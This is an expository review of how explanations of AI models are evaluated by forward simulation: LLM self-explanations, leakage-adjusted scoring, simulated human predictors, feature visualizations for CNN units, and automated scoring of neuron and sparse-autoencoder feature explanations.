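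### Eighteen models and five predictors

The most favourable evidence for self-explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 models in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven data sets. Six data sets consist of records about people, with tasks such as predicting income, diabetes or whether an employee will leave. Each pair had an original question and a follow-up, which used another real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the tested model's answer to the follow-up, with and without its explanation. In both cases they had the original question and answer.

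Explanations improved predictions on average for every model, by 3.8 points for the smallest Qwen 3 model and by up to 10.8 points for one of the Gemma 3 models. Among small models, larger ones tended to write more predictive explanations, but the leading commercial models did not follow this trend.

Part of the gain came from reducing the predictors' bias toward expecting the answer to change. In cases where the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 percent of the time without an explanation and 12 to 20 percent of the time with one. Any explanation gives reasons for the original answer, so it may persuade a predictor that the answer will hold, even if it reveals little about how the model works.

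In the control described earlier, explanations of the same answer written by models from other families produced 88 to 95 percent of the gain. A model's own explanation removed an additional 1.7 to 4.3 percent of the predictors' errors, or roughly half a percentage point to just over one percentage point of accuracy.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there for less than two years, while Claude's emphasized her low salary and junior position. In the follow-up, she had been at the company longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five predictors were right about each model's follow-up answer when they read that model's explanation, and wrong when they read the other model's.

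Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage, which was consistent across all five families, to privileged self-knowledge, information about a model that an outside observer can't get from its inputs and outputs. The advantage may not require a model to observe its own calculations. If training has made a model associate short service with resignations, the same association could shape both its answer and its stated reasons.

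#### The trolley example

The seventh data set contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. In one, the car can continue into a barrier and kill the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The two groups have the same professions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. GPT-5.2's explanation was that staying on course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians, and Claude's was a similar argument against actively causing harm.

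The follow-up swapped the genders, putting the women in the car and the men in the crossing. Nothing in either explanation depended on gender, so a reader would expect both models to continue again, but both chose to swerve. The four men died in each version, which fits a preference for sparing women better than a principle of inaction. One pair of answers can't establish that preference, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. Confirming it would take repeated runs and other scenarios.

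Explanations helped least on these dilemmas, where they removed 6 percent of the predictors' errors, compared with 43 percent on the diabetes records. For one Gemma 3 model, they increased errors on the dilemmas by 30 percent.

#### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. The share of highly misleading explanations ranged from about 6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that an unmarried white woman earned more than $50,000, and its explanation mainly cited her job as an executive. When the record described a divorced black woman in the same job, the model changed its answer, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

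Such omissions were not typical. Across the income records, changes in race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more common, but changes in education and occupation did. The misleading explanations seem to have come more from poor descriptions of how the models weighed relevant features than from concealed bias.

The definition also counts cases in which the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation, so it overstates how often explanations caused the error. Some errors also come from random variation in the models' answers. Even a predictor that knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have removed only 78 percent of the errors. The explanations removed 36 percent, so most of the remaining errors must have other causes.

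### Written reasons and highlighted text

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, put feature attributions into words to compare them directly with self-explanations. Three small language models answered questions about encyclopedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted how they would answer another question about the same passage. An attribution method identified the sentences or words that most influenced each original answer, and a fixed template turned them into text such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

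| Explanation | Gain in exact matches |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 points |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 10 to 17 points |
| Justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | about 2 points |
| Most influential word, in a template | −1 to +1 point |

A whole sentence helped more than a single word, probably because it kept the context. Rewriting the attribution in more fluent English removed most of the benefit, perhaps because it left out details.

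The large gain from reasoning should be interpreted more cautiously. In one example, the follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning had already noted that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, so the predictor correctly inferred that the model would give no answer, which is close to explanation leakage. Reasoning from Llama 3, one of the models, raised prediction accuracy by 24 points for its own answers and by an average of 18 points for the other two models' answers, so most of the reasoning's value came from information about the passage.

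Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking for Qwen 3 models: the explanations the models wrote for users were more predictive than their reasoning, although the reasoning was five times as long. A personal record contains no passage to search, so a short list of the decisive features may be more useful than a long deliberation. Neither study supports a general rule about which form is better.

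### The hummingbird and the dollar bill

Chen and colleagues gave a language model an example of how to write follow-up questions. The original question is whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a single pea on it. The explanation gives the hummingbird's weight as 2 grams and the pea's as 1 gram, so the answer is "no". The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. The expected prediction is "yes", because a dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram.

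But the explanation doesn't mention dollar bills. If the model's answers are based on a bill weighing 2 grams, the model will answer "no" while applying the reasoning it gave, and the reader's prediction will fail because the reader had different information about the bill. A better question would be whether the hummingbird could balance two peas, because the explanation gives both weights and the reader only has to make the same comparison.

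Chen and colleagues told people to rely on their own background knowledge, even though it might differ from the model's, because checking what the model would say about every missing fact would take too long. Mayne and colleagues object that this tests world knowledge as well as the explanation. They also warn against changing only one feature at a time, which can't show how features interact, and against edits that produce impossible cases. One earlier method produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after age 40.

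The choice of follow-up can change the result even when the explanations stay the same. In Hong and Roth's January study, GPT-4's reasoning improved GPT-4.1's predictions by 23 points when the follow-up changed a quantity word, but by only 1 point when it added relevant facts. In the second case, GPT-4.1 was already right 82 percent of the time without the reasoning.

Using real records avoids impossible cases and keeps the follow-up close to the original. It also favours explanations, because every record has the same features and a reason given for one person can easily apply to the next. LIME had also done better on income records than on film reviews. Mayne and colleagues tried their method on written questions about social stereotypes, with follow-ups written by a language model. In this test, explanations removed 9 percent of the errors for Qwen 3 32B and 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B,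 compared with about 35 percent for each in the main test. The subject matter may be part of the reason, since explanations also did badly on the moral dilemmas.

### Why people might gain less

Mayne and colleagues showed that self-explanations contain information that language models can use to predict other models. They did not test whether people can use it, and the only evidence here that comes from people and has a proper baseline is a gain of two points. The two results are compatible because the questions, the explained models and the predictors all differed.

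The predictors' tendency to expect the model's answer to change may partly explain this. Many of Hong and Roth's volunteers already assumed that a similar question would get the same answer, so an explanation could not correct them for wrongly expecting a different one. The volunteers also had to work out what each explanation implied about a new situation, and repeated features helped them less than they would with income records.

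Even the stronger predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study gained only about 5 points. A gain of that size would still be useful to people, and Hong and Roth's sample was too small to rule it out with confidence.

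## Replacing the human predictor with a program

Explanations helped language models far more than they helped people in Hong and Roth's January 2026 study. Researchers still use programs in place of people because human studies are slow and expensive. *ConSim* tested explanations of text classifiers in 24,560 experimental settings, with a language model making all the predictions for about $7. Adding one method to one of Colin and colleagues' human tasks cost roughly $50. Programs can also learn from thousands of examples, while people in these studies usually saw a few dozen.

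The formula for simulatability stays the same when h(x) is a program's prediction, but the score no longer depends on whether people notice, understand and remember the useful information in an explanation. It depends on whether the explanation contains that information in a form that the program can use. To replace the human predictor, researchers have trained models to imitate the explained model, trained agents on the material that participants would see, and given general-purpose language models written instructions.

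### Simulators trained to imitate a model

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied prose explanations in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, using two tasks: answering multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Such explanations usually give away the answer. Even human-written ones did so about 85 percent of the time on the first task and 97 percent on the second, so discarding every explanation that did so would have left very few to study.

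The simulator was T5, a language model that the researchers trained further to predict the explained model's outputs. During this training they randomly hid either the question or the explanation, so that T5 learned to predict from each alone. They then calculated a leakage-adjusted score, LAS, as follows:

1. For each test item, T5 predicts the output from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together.
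2. An item counts as leaking if T5 is right from the explanation alone.
3. Among the leaking items, the researchers subtract T5's accuracy with the question alone from its accuracy with both. They do the same among the non-leaking items.
4. They average the two differences, giving each group equal weight.

LAS = ½ × (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. Accuracy rises from 70 to 95 percent on those items and falls from 60 to 50 percent on the other 20. The ordinary predictive gain is 18 points, but LAS is (25 − 10) / 2 = 7.5 points.

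The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the everyday questions, T5 correctly predicted 92.3 percent of one model's answers when given that model's explanations, and 90.1 percent of people's answers when given theirs. But the human explanations had the higher LAS score, 14.7 compared with −1.3 for the model's.

Equal weighting also makes the score depend heavily on rare items. If 97 percent of explanations leak, each non-leaking item counts about 32 times as much as each leaking one. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explanations*, raised the more basic objection that the score could still be high if all explanations but one named the output, because the gain on leaking items includes the full benefit of being told the answer. If every explanation named the output, there would be no non-leaking group and the score would be undefined.

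Pruthi and colleagues avoided the problem by providing explanations only during training. A "student" model learned to imitate a "teacher", a version of BERT that classified film reviews, and then predicted the teacher's output for new reviews without explanations. Each explanation marked the 10 percent of words that an attribution method scored highest. In one version, training penalised the student for attending to other words. In another, the student had to predict both the teacher's output and which words the explanation marked.

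To check that leakage no longer helped, the researchers tested a trick explanation that marked the opening words of positive reviews and the next few words of negative ones. It would have revealed every output if students had seen it at test time, but it did not help them in this setup. With 600 training examples, genuine highlights made by people raised a student's accuracy at predicting labels assigned by people from 75.5 to 81.5 percent.

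Among the automatic methods, the teacher's attention weights and integrated gradients helped students most, and LIME and plain gradients helped least. Attention weights added 1.4 to 2.6 points for students similar to BERT and up to 7 points for a simpler network. The rankings from different students and training methods agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. LIME ranked first on two common faithfulness measures, which delete the marked words or keep only those words. Pruthi and colleagues suggest this is because LIME works by altering texts in a similar way.

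In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) fed attribution maps directly into the attention of a student model that learned to translate. Attention maps were again among the most helpful, but integrated gradients did much less well than in the film-review study. The student also had the maps at test time, and they could reveal part of the answer because they depended on the target translation.

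The researchers found that students did best with the maps that another network of the same type could most easily reproduce. A high score may therefore show that an explanation's format suits the student. Attention maps have an advantage when the student is a network built around attention, but that advantage may not carry over to a person looking at highlighted words.

### Agents trained on what participants see

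*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimEvals, which are based on the design of a planned human study. The researcher turns each question, together with the explanation and anything else participants would see, into a training example labelled with the correct answer, then trains a separate agent on the examples for each condition. Each agent's accuracy on new questions shows how much the material in its condition reveals about the answer.

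The researchers compared agents with people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation on income records, for which they used Hase and Bansal's human results. In the second, participants judged whether a model's output would rise if a given feature increased. In the third, participants judged whether a model's training data contained an error. To create the error, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10 percent of the high earners with the average age, 38. For each of the last two tasks, they recruited 80 online workers, 20 per condition. One condition used a GAM, a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

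| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

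In the last two tasks, people did significantly better with exactly the explanations that had clearly helped the agents. Smaller differences between agents did not reliably predict differences between people. SHAP raised the agent's accuracy on the second task by almost 5 points, but people with SHAP scored 7 points lower than people without an explanation, though this difference was not significant.

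The agents were also far more accurate than people. LIME's explanations contained nearly all the information needed for the second task, but only some of the workers learned to use it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, and warn against using an agent's accuracy to predict human accuracy.

Agents can help with other design choices, such as how many records to include in each question. When each question in the third task included only one record, the agent with SHAP was right 63 percent of the time. With 100 records it was almost always right, so the researchers showed people scatter plots of 1,000 records.

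The agent and the people reached the same ranking on forward simulation, but they took different tests, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks in the table. The agent saw LIME's weights for the record whose output it had to predict, so its perfect score probably reflects leakage. Hase and Bansal hid the explanations from people during their forward simulation test, and their figures for income records also include counterfactual questions.

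### Prompted language models

*ConSim* (2025) uses a language model as the predictor, without training it. The prompt contains a description of a classification task and 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, and the model predicts the outputs for 20 new texts. The explanations list the concepts that matter for each class and for each of the first 20 texts. Raw scores from different settings are not comparable, so *ConSim* ranks the explanation methods within each setting. It then orders the methods by how many others they beat, where one method beats another if it ranks higher in more settings.

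In September 2026, Poché and colleagues repeated the experiment with new classifiers, six data sets and four open-weight language models. The methods ranked in broadly the same order as before, but explanations changed the predictions so little that the researchers asked whether the simulators were using them at all.

One prompt contained only the task description and the class names, with no examples, outputs or explanations. Simulators with this prompt still scored above 0.7 on several data sets, although the classifier was right on only half of the test items. On such a balanced set,

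score = ½ × (share of correct outputs matched) + ½ × (share of errors matched)

A simulator that matches every correct output gets 0.5 from the first term. To reach 0.7, it needs another 0.2 from the second, so it must match 40 percent of the classifier's errors. If it matches only 90 percent of the correct outputs, it must match half of the errors.

A balanced test set limits a knowledgeable guesser to 50 percent only if the guesser's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but two language models may misread the same sarcastic review or disagree with the same doubtful label. A simulator can then reproduce many of the classifier's errors just by attempting the task itself.

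Poché and colleagues call this the shortcut hypothesis: the simulators mostly solve the task, and the explanations cause only small changes. Several results support it:

- On long film reviews, simulators without examples gave the true label over 90 percent of the time. With every type of prompt, they matched the classifier on only 45 to 53 percent of reviews.
- For three of the four simulators, concept explanations generally added one to three points. Justifications in prose did not reliably help any of the three. For the fourth and weakest simulator, every kind of explanation lowered the average score.
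- When classifying biographies, one method described the concept for dentists with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class. The average scores with the two methods were identical.
- Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even if it disagreed, generally lowered its score.

The explanations helped most when the simulators had to separate similar emotions such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly was harder. The simulators may have ignored the explanations, or the explanations may have contained little of use. But the pattern appeared with all three kinds of explanation (concepts, attributions and prose), so a fault in the test is more likely than a separate failure of each kind.

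*ConSim* tried to block the shortcut by replacing class names with labels such as "Class_0", so the simulator had to work out what each label meant from the examples and explanations. To test this, Poché and colleagues created an explanation that only named the class, for instance by linking "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon".

This explanation was no better than none when the class names were visible, but when they were hidden, it scored about 2 points above the best real method and about 14 points above no explanation. It helped by revealing which class each label stood for, and it would do the same for any other classifier with the same classes. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because words like "dentistry" and "teeth" identify the class just as well.

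Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the model's errors in the test set, adding a baseline that only leaks the label, and using tasks that a language model can't easily solve from prior knowledge. They also advise using several capable simulators, reporting each one's results separately, repeating the test with many random samples, and publishing effect sizes as well as significance. Unfamiliar tasks seem especially important, because even with more errors in the test set, a simulator that makes the same errors as the model can predict its answers by solving the task itself.

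Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models might use explanations better. Mayne and colleagues' simulators, for example, did respond to the details of explanations.

### How closely programs match people

Hase and colleagues tested their simulator, T5, by making the same predictions themselves. Three of them made 1,800 predictions covering 600 items, predicting each item from the question, from the explanation and from both. Their results for which explanations leaked matched T5's on 78 percent of items (a rank correlation of 0.53).

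T5 and the human predictor agreed less on whether an explanation helped, with a correlation of 0.29. Explanations corrected T5's wrong prediction on 159 items, but corrected the human's on only 50 of those. On most of the rest, the explanation made no difference to the person, who could often predict the output without it. Explanations that misled T5 usually did not mislead people.

Pruthi and colleagues ran a small human version of their test. Thirty online workers each read 40 film reviews with highlighted words and then predicted the teacher's output for 20 new reviews, half of which the teacher had got wrong. Workers were right 68 percent of the time after studying LIME highlights, 69 percent after attention highlights and 75 percent after random ones. With so few workers, none of the differences was significant, so the study neither supports nor refutes the students' ranking.

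Hong and Roth compared a language model's individual predictions with those of their volunteers. The two predicted the same answer 60.1 percent of the time without explanations and 59.1 percent with them. Suppose the language model is right 80 percent of the time and the volunteers 61 percent. They would agree on about 57 percent of yes/no questions if their errors were unrelated, and on 81 percent if their errors overlapped as much as possible. The observed agreement is close to the first figure, which suggests that the language model and the volunteers tended to get quite different questions wrong.

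A program could disagree with people about single items and still correctly identify the best explanation. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a human study of counterfactual and causal explanations with language models and reproduced most of its conclusions. The results depended on the model and on whether it retained earlier questions. *ConSim* cites this work as its evidence that simulated users tend to agree with people, but one successful repetition is limited support for using them to study other explanations.

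Behavioural scientists have the same problem with simulated participants in general. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, discuss a comparison that covered 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. These are the highest figures across several models. Still, human studies of explanations often find no clear effect, so a simulated experiment could easily show a benefit that people don't get.

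Other work from 2026 also found mixed results. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used a study in which people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with feedback from an AI system. Some language models reproduced the direction of the human effects, while others exaggerated or distorted their size. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) found that GPT-4o did not accurately reproduce the behaviour of 30 people. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes that simulated answers can change with the prompt's wording, the order of the options and the response format. It treats simulated answers as evidence about people only if researchers have established that they correspond to human answers.

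Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of using simulated answers. Researchers can use them to explore, for example to find a confusing instruction or choose between designs, and then test the result on people. To estimate a human effect, they need to correct the simulated answers with human data. In the simplest version, people and the program both answer a shared set of questions:

corrected gain = average simulated gain + average of (human gain − simulated gain) on the shared questions

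If a program gains 15 points from an explanation over a large set of questions, but gains 12 points more than people do on the questions that both answer, the corrected estimate of people's gain is 3 points. This correction removes the program's bias if the shared questions are representative of the rest.

The human effort this saves depends on the correlation, r, between the two sets of gains. With unlimited simulated answers, the best possible correction makes each human answer worth 1 / (1 − r²) answers without it. At the correlation of 0.29 that Hase and colleagues found, this is about 1.09, which saves less than a tenth of the human answers. Better simulators could save much more, but researchers have to measure the correlation for their own task.

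### Which questions need people

A program can test whether an explanation contains information that helps predict a model's behavior, and whether that information goes beyond the answer itself. It can do this for many methods and thousands of inputs, more than a human study could cover. Automatic scoring of explanations for single neurons also relies on this scale. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* recommends that explanations pass automatic tests of faithfulness before researchers show them to people, since a human study of unfaithful explanations may measure only a placebo effect.

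When an explanation doesn't improve a program's predictions, the result is harder to interpret than when it does. If a well-trained agent learns nothing from an explanation, people probably won't either, unless they can draw on knowledge the agent lacks, such as what snow looks like. If a prompted language model's score doesn't change, the model may have given its own answer to the question instead of predicting the other model's. Researchers can check for this by giving it an explanation known to be informative, on a task it can't already solve.

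Researchers need human participants to measure how much an explanation helps people, how long people take to understand it, and whether it makes them overconfident. A program's 15-point gain from an explanation is not a reliable estimate of the human gain, even if the program ranks explanations correctly. To support claims about human understanding, researchers need human predictions, with and without the explanation, on at least a sample of the items the program was tested on.

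## Predicting what a single unit inside a network responds to

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network through its internal parts, so an explanation often concerns a single unit rather than the whole model. Researchers can still test it by forward simulation if they ask people to predict the unit's activation, the number it produces when the network processes an input, instead of the model's output. If the explanation is good, people's predictions should be close to the actual activations on inputs they have not seen.

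In a convolutional image network, the unit is usually a channel, which responds to the same pattern at every position in a picture. Researchers average its values over all positions to get one activation. That number is too hard to guess exactly, so participants predict which of two pictures activates the unit more. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

### Synthetic images and photographs

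Feature visualization is a popular way to explain a channel. A program starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the channel's activation. The result tends to look noisy, so researchers add constraints that favour smoother, more natural images. Supporters argued that these synthetic images isolate what makes a unit respond. Photographs can't do this as well, because dog eyes, for instance, nearly always appear with dog faces.

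*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first test of whether such images help people predict activations inside a network. The network was Inception V1, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. In each trial, participants saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly, and learned whether they were right.

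The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic reference images and close to 50 percent with no reference images. Accuracy rose to 92 percent with real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking. Photographs were ahead even when participants saw only one reference image, at 73 percent compared with about 65 percent. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than lay people (p = 0.44), although a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample this small. It also didn't matter much whether the channels were random or came from a published selection of especially interpretable ones.

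The photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues defend testing on natural images because people want to know how a network responds to them. This is reasonable, but the task also lets people succeed by matching similar pictures. Someone who sees nine pictures of dogs can pick the test picture with a dog in it without knowing whether the channel responds to eyes, fur or the whole face.

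### Covering part of the picture

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that made matching much less useful. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Since both copies showed the same scene, participants needed to know which part of it affected the channel most.

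The researchers recruited 323 people online and gave each person only one kind of reference image. They tested synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The table compares the results with those of the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

| Reference images | Which photograph activates the channel more? | Which covered copy activates it more? |
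|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

Every kind of reference image helped, but by only 6 to 8 points, and no kind was significantly better than another. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points, so a small difference between synthetic images and photographs is possible, but a 10-point advantage for photographs, like the one in the earlier experiment, is unlikely.

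The 60 percent baseline is better than chance, which people can beat by assuming that a channel responds to the main object, or that covering a patch of plain sky won't change much. The researchers applied each rule mechanically, and each was right 63 percent of the time. People with the best reference images therefore scored only about 5 points higher than they could have with a simple rule and no explanation. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

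Better synthetic images may help more. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later study that used the same task with 174 participants and three networks. It reports that people were significantly more likely to choose correctly with images from a newer method, MACO, than with those from the method tested in 2021.

### Nine networks and less extreme pictures

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the original two-photograph task to test whether larger networks have units that are easier to understand. One reason to expect this was that a larger network has more units, so a single unit might not have to respond to several unrelated things. Another was that networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

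The study tested 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed quality checks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. People scored about 80 percent on every network when given photographs as references, and photographs again helped more than synthetic images. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (the Inception V1 of the earlier experiments), and some of the newest were slightly harder.

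The 80 percent score came from extreme cases, the test pictures that activated each unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the experiment with the same reference images but took the test pictures from the 99th percentile of activations. These pictures still activate the unit more than 99 percent of pictures do.

Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and dropped further when the test pictures came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. With synthetic reference images, it fell almost to chance. The units that people predicted well in the easy version were not reliably the easy ones in the harder versions.

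The harder version might be unfair if moderately strong activations came from a separate kind of picture that the reference images never showed. The researchers checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since what a unit responds to could change gradually even if the distribution is smooth. Accuracy also naturally drops somewhat when the two test pictures produce more similar activations.

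Even so, the result shows a limit on what people can learn from an explanation made from extreme examples. A unit may respond to a certain texture of fur, strongly in dog faces, which show it best, and moderately in blankets and dry grass. If the nine pictures that produce its strongest responses all show dog faces, a viewer will conclude that the unit detects dog faces. That rule predicts the strongest responses but fails on the pictures that make up nearly all of the network's ordinary input.

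### Ruling out the wrong picture

A human study from May 2026 exposed another weakness in the two-photograph task. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with pictures from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. If the task required knowing what the unit responds to, people should have scored 50 percent.

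Participants scored 60.0 percent for units from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6 percent for units from ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could apparently reject the test picture that resembled the weakly activating references. Three participants in the 2020 experiments had already mentioned how much they relied on those references.

In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32, at 83 percent to 80 percent. Measured from these new baselines, the ranking reverses, with ViT-B/32 about 26 points up and ResNet-50 23. The original scores still have value, because knowing what a unit ignores is knowledge about the unit. But if elimination is easier for one network than another, the raw scores can't show which network has units that people understand better.

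### Language models as explainers and simulators

Human tests of this kind are expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, more than 40 times as many.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 in place of people for both halves of the work. Their method has three steps:

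1. GPT-4 reads text excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation at each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short explanation such as "days of the week".
2. GPT-4, now in the role of simulator, sees only the explanation and some other excerpts, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. A program calculates the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which is the explanation's score.

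If s is the predicted activation, a the actual one, and s̄ and ā their averages over all tokens, then

score = Σ (s − s̄)(a − ā) / √[ Σ (s − s̄)² × Σ (a − ā)² ]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. Suppose the explanation is "days of the week". The first row of this table shows the activations the simulator predicts, and the other rows show two neurons that might have received this explanation.

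| | Shops | close | on | Monday | and | Thursday | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | |
| Neuron A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.93 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |

Neuron A gets a high score even though both predicted numbers are too large, because correlation does not depend on overall scale. Neuron B responds to Monday but not to Thursday, and a single false alarm in six tokens lowers its score by more than a third of a perfect score.

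According to OpenAI's summary of the work, more than 1,000 of the 307,200 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports an average score of 0.147 for neurons in one layer. Scores were lower when the model being explained was larger.

OpenAI found that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote, and Atkinson and Feucht note that GPT-4 had not reached human performance as a simulator either. Bills and colleagues also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, to rule out the possibility that GPT-4 was writing explanations only GPT-4 could use. Preference is weaker evidence than a prediction test, though.

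### High scores for wrong explanations

A typical test used ten excerpts, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score on such a set. Imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the simulator gets them right. The mistake appears only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance is

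1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The explanation will therefore look perfect about 199 times in 200, although half of what it claims is false.

EleutherAI, a research group, uses a unit that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't" to show how an explanation can be too broad or too narrow. The explanation "the word stop" is too broad because it covers everything the unit responds to (high recall) but also much that the unit ignores (low precision). The explanation "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't" (high precision, low recall). The correlation score favours broad explanations because a test set built from the excerpts that activate the unit most strongly contains few of the cases that a broad explanation gets wrong.

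Huang and colleagues wrote new sentences to test 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons were active in only 64 percent of the cases where their explanations predicted activity, and the explanations covered only half of the cases where the neurons were active. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" and to part of a sentence about Philadelphia, but not to "Thursday". The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero. But explanations randomly paired with neurons scored zero on the same test, so the original explanations did contain information, though much less than a score of 0.8 suggests.

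### Features from sparse autoencoders

The scores are poor partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) quotes a description of neurons that respond to "five or six different things with no discernible pattern". A short explanation cannot correctly describe everything such a neuron responds to.

Since 2023, researchers have therefore mostly explained features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained on the activations of one layer of the model. Its encoder turns the layer's list of numbers into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original list from the few that remain:

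z = TopK( W₁x + b ), x̂ = W₂z

x is the layer's activations, TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Each entry of z is a feature. The autoencoders in the 2026 study by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues turned 768 activations into 7,680 features, with at most 38 active at once. Because so few can be active together, each tends to specialise, and many respond to one recognisable thing.

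Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper way of scoring explanations for them. A feature is silent on almost all text, so it matters less how strongly it responds than whether it responds at all. Their two most widely used tests both ask a language model for a yes-or-no prediction:

- In detection, the model reads the explanation and an excerpt, and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
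- In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether the marks fit the explanation.

As in the image experiments, explanations written from only the strongest examples described those examples precisely but missed much of what the feature responded to. Explanations written from examples sampled at random across the whole range of activation covered more, but sometimes described the strongest cases less well. Sampling evenly from every level of activation could make the explanations too vague to be useful.

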